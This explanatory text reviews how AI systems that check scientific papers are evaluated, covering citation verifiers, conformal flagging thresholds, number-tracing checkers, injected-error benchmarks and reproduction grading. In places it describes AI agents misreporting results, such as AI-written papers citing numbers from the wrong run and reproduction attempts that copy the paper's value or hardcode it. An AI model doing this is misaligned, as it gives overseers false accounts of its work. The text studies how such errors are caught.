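The verifiers also disagree about which citations to flag. On 300 cited sentences, agreement between pairs of verifiers was 0.90 to 0.96 for "supported" but only 0.27 to 0.30 for "unsupported". Each figure is the number of sentences to which both verifiers gave that verdict, divided by the average of their two totals for it. For example, if each verifier flags 20 of the 300 sentences and they share 6 flags, agreement is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 on flags. Both leave 266 sentences unflagged, so agreement on the rest is 266 ÷ 280 = 0.95. A rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the report names the verifier.

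### A flagging rule with a guaranteed detection rate

Goo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the detection rate in advance, rather than trying to find a better verifier. The method needs a verifier that scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the cited passage is to support the sentence.

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
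2. Choose the share α of unsupported citations that may slip through, for example 10%.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and use the k-th score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled citations and an α of 10%, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest labelled score. This holds for any distribution of scores.

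The "+ 1" matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled citations, k is 24 and the expected detection rate is 24 ÷ 26, or 92%. A threshold set without the correction detected only 85% at that size.

The guarantee covers only the detection rate. A verifier that gave random scores would also meet it by flagging about 90% of all citations, including the supported ones. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled citations, so the threshold from any one set may give a detection rate below the guaranteed one.

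Unsupported citations like those the verifier will encounter in use are hard to find. For calibration, Goo and colleagues paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper. These pairs are easy to reject, and their average score was 0.20. Real citation errors are often subtler. In one example from their audit, a sentence says that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage says only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. The human-labelled unsupported claims in SciFact averaged 0.50, and a threshold set to catch 90% of the easy pairs caught only 37% of these claims.

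Setting the threshold on harder examples restores the guarantee but produces more flags. With the threshold set on easy examples, the verifier flagged only 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's, but that threshold also gave the low detection rate. If 5% of citations are unsupported, an evaluator has to label about 2,000 randomly chosen citations to find 99 unsupported ones. Labelling only the citations that the verifier scores low would take less work, but the same verification bias would make the threshold too low.

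### Numbers in AI-written papers

When an AI agent runs experiments and writes the paper, its files show where each number came from. The section on agreement described how two annotators labelled such numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Of the 53 numbers that the annotators couldn't trace to the right result, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. One paper, for example, reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Searching the files for the number would not reveal such mistakes.

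Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict checker that contains no language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the sentence or table cell containing that number. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, neighbouring values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies a number only if its score passes a threshold and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

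In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the matching entry was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify an encoder result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

| Method | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 53) | Traceable numbers not accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 50 | 0 |
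| Strict checker | 7 | 80 |
| AI verifier (Claude Opus 5.5) | 19 | about 8 |

The strict checker is better at keeping out wrong numbers, and 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. But 80 of the 126 it didn't certify were traceable too. If those 126 counted as flags, the precision would be 37%, compared with about 81% for the AI verifier, so the checker's negative verdict is best treated as "uncertain". Certified numbers are overrepresented in the sample, and in the papers as a whole the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers.

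The two methods work well together. Among the 129 numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable, so people could concentrate on the rest. The AI verifier relied on the checker to find the evidence, so its results don't show how well it would do if it had to search the files itself.

A verifier that leaves many items open is useful as long as its developer reports how many. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* shows why this number matters. The benchmark tests whether having a team of AI agents criticise and try to refute scientific claims reduces the number of false ones accepted. Its main measure is the share of accepted claims that are false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that this share was undefined in many conditions, presumably because they had accepted nothing. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, and 75% of the claims it accepted were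 false. Any system that accepts nearly everything will have a figure close to the share of false claims in the test, so the 75% may reflect the test more than GPT-5.4. Coverage and the detection rate would have revealed both problems.

### SPOT and its fixed list of errors

SPOT, an early benchmark for finding errors in whole papers, contains 83 papers with 91 errors. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*) took the errors from authors' withdrawal notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged.

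The best model in May 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the scoring rule still matters. Son and colleagues treated their list as complete and counted every flag that didn't match it as false. At the published rates, o3 found about 19 errors and raised roughly 300 other flags. If experts had confirmed one in ten of those, its precision would have been about 15%.

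Based on case studies in mathematics and materials science, Son and colleagues think it very unlikely that the papers in SPOT contain real errors missing from their list. But the list includes only errors that someone noticed and the papers' authors admitted. Low precision on SPOT could therefore mean that the agent flagged things that aren't errors, that the list is incomplete, or both.

### 357 injected errors at three levels of severity

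An evaluator who plants errors in a paper knows every error that was added, though not those already there. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) uses 100 planted errors this way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that also measures how detection changes with the severity of the error.

The dataset contains 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models involved. Each paper has a clean copy and three copies with four errors each, one of each type. Across those three copies, each type of error appears once at each of three severity levels. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there are 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

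| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Quoted value slightly off | Limits of the cited finding left out | Cited conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | Abstract and text differ in the second decimal | Digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Sum replaced by a product | Units that don't match |
| General | Typo | Methods and results disagree | Abstract contradicts the text |

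A language model proposed each edit, and a program checked that it changed exactly one passage and that the paper still compiled. These checks can't show that the edit introduced a detectable error. One edit changed a count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269, but the abstract gives the total only as about 290,000, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the change. Another removed the words "Schechter-like" from the description of a cited model, which left the sentence vaguer but still true. Because the test includes edits like these, no reviewer should be expected to score 100%.

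Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems. Eight came from running three language models and the coding agent Claude Code, which used Claude Opus 4.7, with both a one-sentence prompt and long instructions. Three more were existing AI reviewers, and the last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which sends a paper to separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. The team froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics preprints appeared, which was sensible because it had built both the system and the test.

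| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
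| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not run | Below 9% | Not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% | – | – |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% | – | – |

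Skepthical had the best total in astrophysics, at 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt had the best in machine learning, at 81.1%. Only Skepthical's lead is larger than chance would explain. The last two rows are small open-weight models, which also had the highest shares of false flags.

Prompts matter as much here as in reference checking. Claude Code found more than twice as many errors in both fields with the long prompt as with the short one. In astrophysics, it wrote and ran 21 scripts with the long prompt and none with the short one, though it had the same tools both times.

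Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt, which raised GPT-5.5's score in astrophysics to 68.9% and reduced Skepthical's lead to 1.7 points. But with this prompt, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags were false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. Skepthical's advantage over a well-prompted single model is therefore mostly that it raises fewer false alarms.

Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves cited papers, found 46.7% of them, and no other system in the table found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. Severity was also a poor predictor of difficulty across error types. On average, the systems other than the two small models found 54% of the subtle general errors, such as typos, but only 24% of the blatant citation errors.

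### Flags on clean copies

Clean copies have no injected errors, but they are real papers, so they probably contain a few errors of their own. On the 15 clean astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 flags. Under SPOT's rule, all 106 would have counted as false. Zubeldia and colleagues had each flag judged separately, and only about three were clearly false.

This approach is much better, but the low percentages need caution. Flags that the judges found ambiguous don't count as false, so the true shares of false flags could be higher. AI judges assessed the general and citation flags, and they often disagreed. The correlations between their votes on general flags ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had found an injected error. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, and it may favour Skepthical. These flags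 were also the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

People checked few of the AI judges' verdicts. One author, without seeing those verdicts, judged whether the twelve systems had found the injected errors in a single astrophysics paper, and agreed with the AI judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the AI judges credited a detection that the author rejected. Removing those five lowers the average detection rate for that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%. If the AI judges over-credited detections at the same rate on every paper, Skepthical's 70.6% would be about 63%, but one paper is too little evidence for such a correction. Nobody checked the verdicts on false flags by hand.

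Another design tests reviewers on both harmful and harmless edits. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI reviewing, Dycke and Gurevych made 931 edits to 133 accepted papers. Of these, 391 break a link between a claim and its support, and 540 leave the paper's soundness unchanged. An evaluator can then calculate a false-positive rate in the usual sense, as the share of harmless edits that a reviewer objects to.

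### When one false alarm disqualifies a review

*SciReview* shows how strongly the penalty for false alarms affects a ranking. In this benchmark, experts write a research text and insert a few plausible conceptual errors. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When any false alarm reduced a run's score to zero, GPT-5.4's average fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. If GPT-5.4 found a similar share of the errors in each run, roughly five in six runs contained at least one false alarm.

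As with references, the strict rule suits automatic decisions better than it suits authors revising their own drafts. It also depends heavily on the list of errors being complete, because a reviewer that reports a single real error missing from the list would lose the whole score.

### Asking experts about every criticism

The most direct solution to an incomplete list is not to use one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether it came with enough evidence.

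Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five points per paper, while human reviewers raised almost nine on average. A person who reported only their five strongest points might score higher.

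About 26% of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review. An evaluator who used the human reviews as the answer key would count all of these as false, including the good ones.

The study also suggests how incomplete such a key is. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points in the first one's report. If reviewers chose their points independently, each report would cover about a quarter of everything worth raising, and three reports together would cover 1 − 0.742³, or 59%. Real coverage is probably lower, since reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems. Adding AI reviewers helps only to a limited extent, because they repeat each other far more than people do. The overlap was 21.0% between two AI systems and 3.1% between two people.

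The scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms, or about ten minutes on each. At that rate, rating every flag from twelve systems on 15 papers, with seven flags per paper, would take about 200 hours, which helps explain why Zubeldia and colleagues relied on AI judges. A faster compromise is to combine the flags from all the systems, merge duplicates, and have experts judge a random sample without knowing which system raised each flag. The evaluator can add the confirmed errors to the list and rescore every system against it.

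### Right verdict, wrong reason

Tests with known flaws are also important for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. In the methods being studied, a model might criticise another's answer, or two models might debate it in front of a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments only measure whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects the answer. A judge can reject a flawed proof because of a step that is fine, and that kind of success may not carry over to harder problems. If debates work less well on harder questions, researchers also need to know whether the judge failed to follow a sound argument or a debater won with a false one. To investigate either problem, they need answers whose flaws experts have already located. *FindTheFlaws* provides five sets of these, covering medicine, mathematics,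 science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), along with solutions that experts have confirmed are correct. It scores whether a model recognises that a solution is flawed separately from whether it identifies the flaw. One part of the programming set consists only of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason.

### Grading a reproduction

Before an agent tries to reproduce a paper, the evaluator has to decide which result to test and how closely the agent must match it. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers in *RECLAIM*. For each paper, they chose the experiment that takes the fewest resources to run while still supporting the main claim. They recorded its settings, the measure, the reported value and the result a run must reach. One target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. They also limited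 the computing time for each attempt.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, grades each attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as reproduced. The auditor treats the agent's report as unproven. It traces the reported number to the run that produced it, checks the data and settings, and can recalculate the result from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. The attempt scores zero if the agent copied the number from the paper or wrote it directly into the code.

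Three people graded all 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their grades, the auditor's F1 was 0.82, with "reproduced" as the positive result. The auditor gave that verdict 73 times. If the people gave it about as often, they disagreed with the auditor on roughly 26 attempts. With "not reproduced" as the positive result, F1 would then be about 0.96. The 0.82 is more informative because it implies that people rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions the auditor accepted. With one grader per attempt, the comparison can't show who was right.

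The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rates were 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it had to write the code. With rates this low, a failed reproduction is weak evidence that a paper is faulty. If all the published results in the easiest group are sound, an editor who treated every failure as a sign of a faulty paper would wrongly flag 59% of them. More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of the time available.

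RECLAIM measures how well agents reproduce results, but its targets don't include results known to be wrong, so it can't measure how often agents detect errors. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) is closer to a test of a verifier because agents must assess the reproducibility of 112 social-science papers, including whether the results are consistent with each paper.

*ReproRepo* (2026) takes its labels from GitHub issues, in which users of a paper's public code have reported problems. The benchmark gives an agent the paper and a copy of the code, and the agent must predict the problems that users would report. It may not run the code, search the web or see the issues. A language model then compares the agent's findings with the issues and distinguishes exact matches from related ones.

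The collection covers 1,149 machine-learning papers, and the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one related problem for about 90% of them. This standard is easy to meet when a repository has many issues, and an agent can improve its chances by listing more problems. A finding that matches no issue may still be correct, because a little-used repository may have serious faults that nobody has reported. Running the code for a random sample of the unmatched findings would show how many are real.
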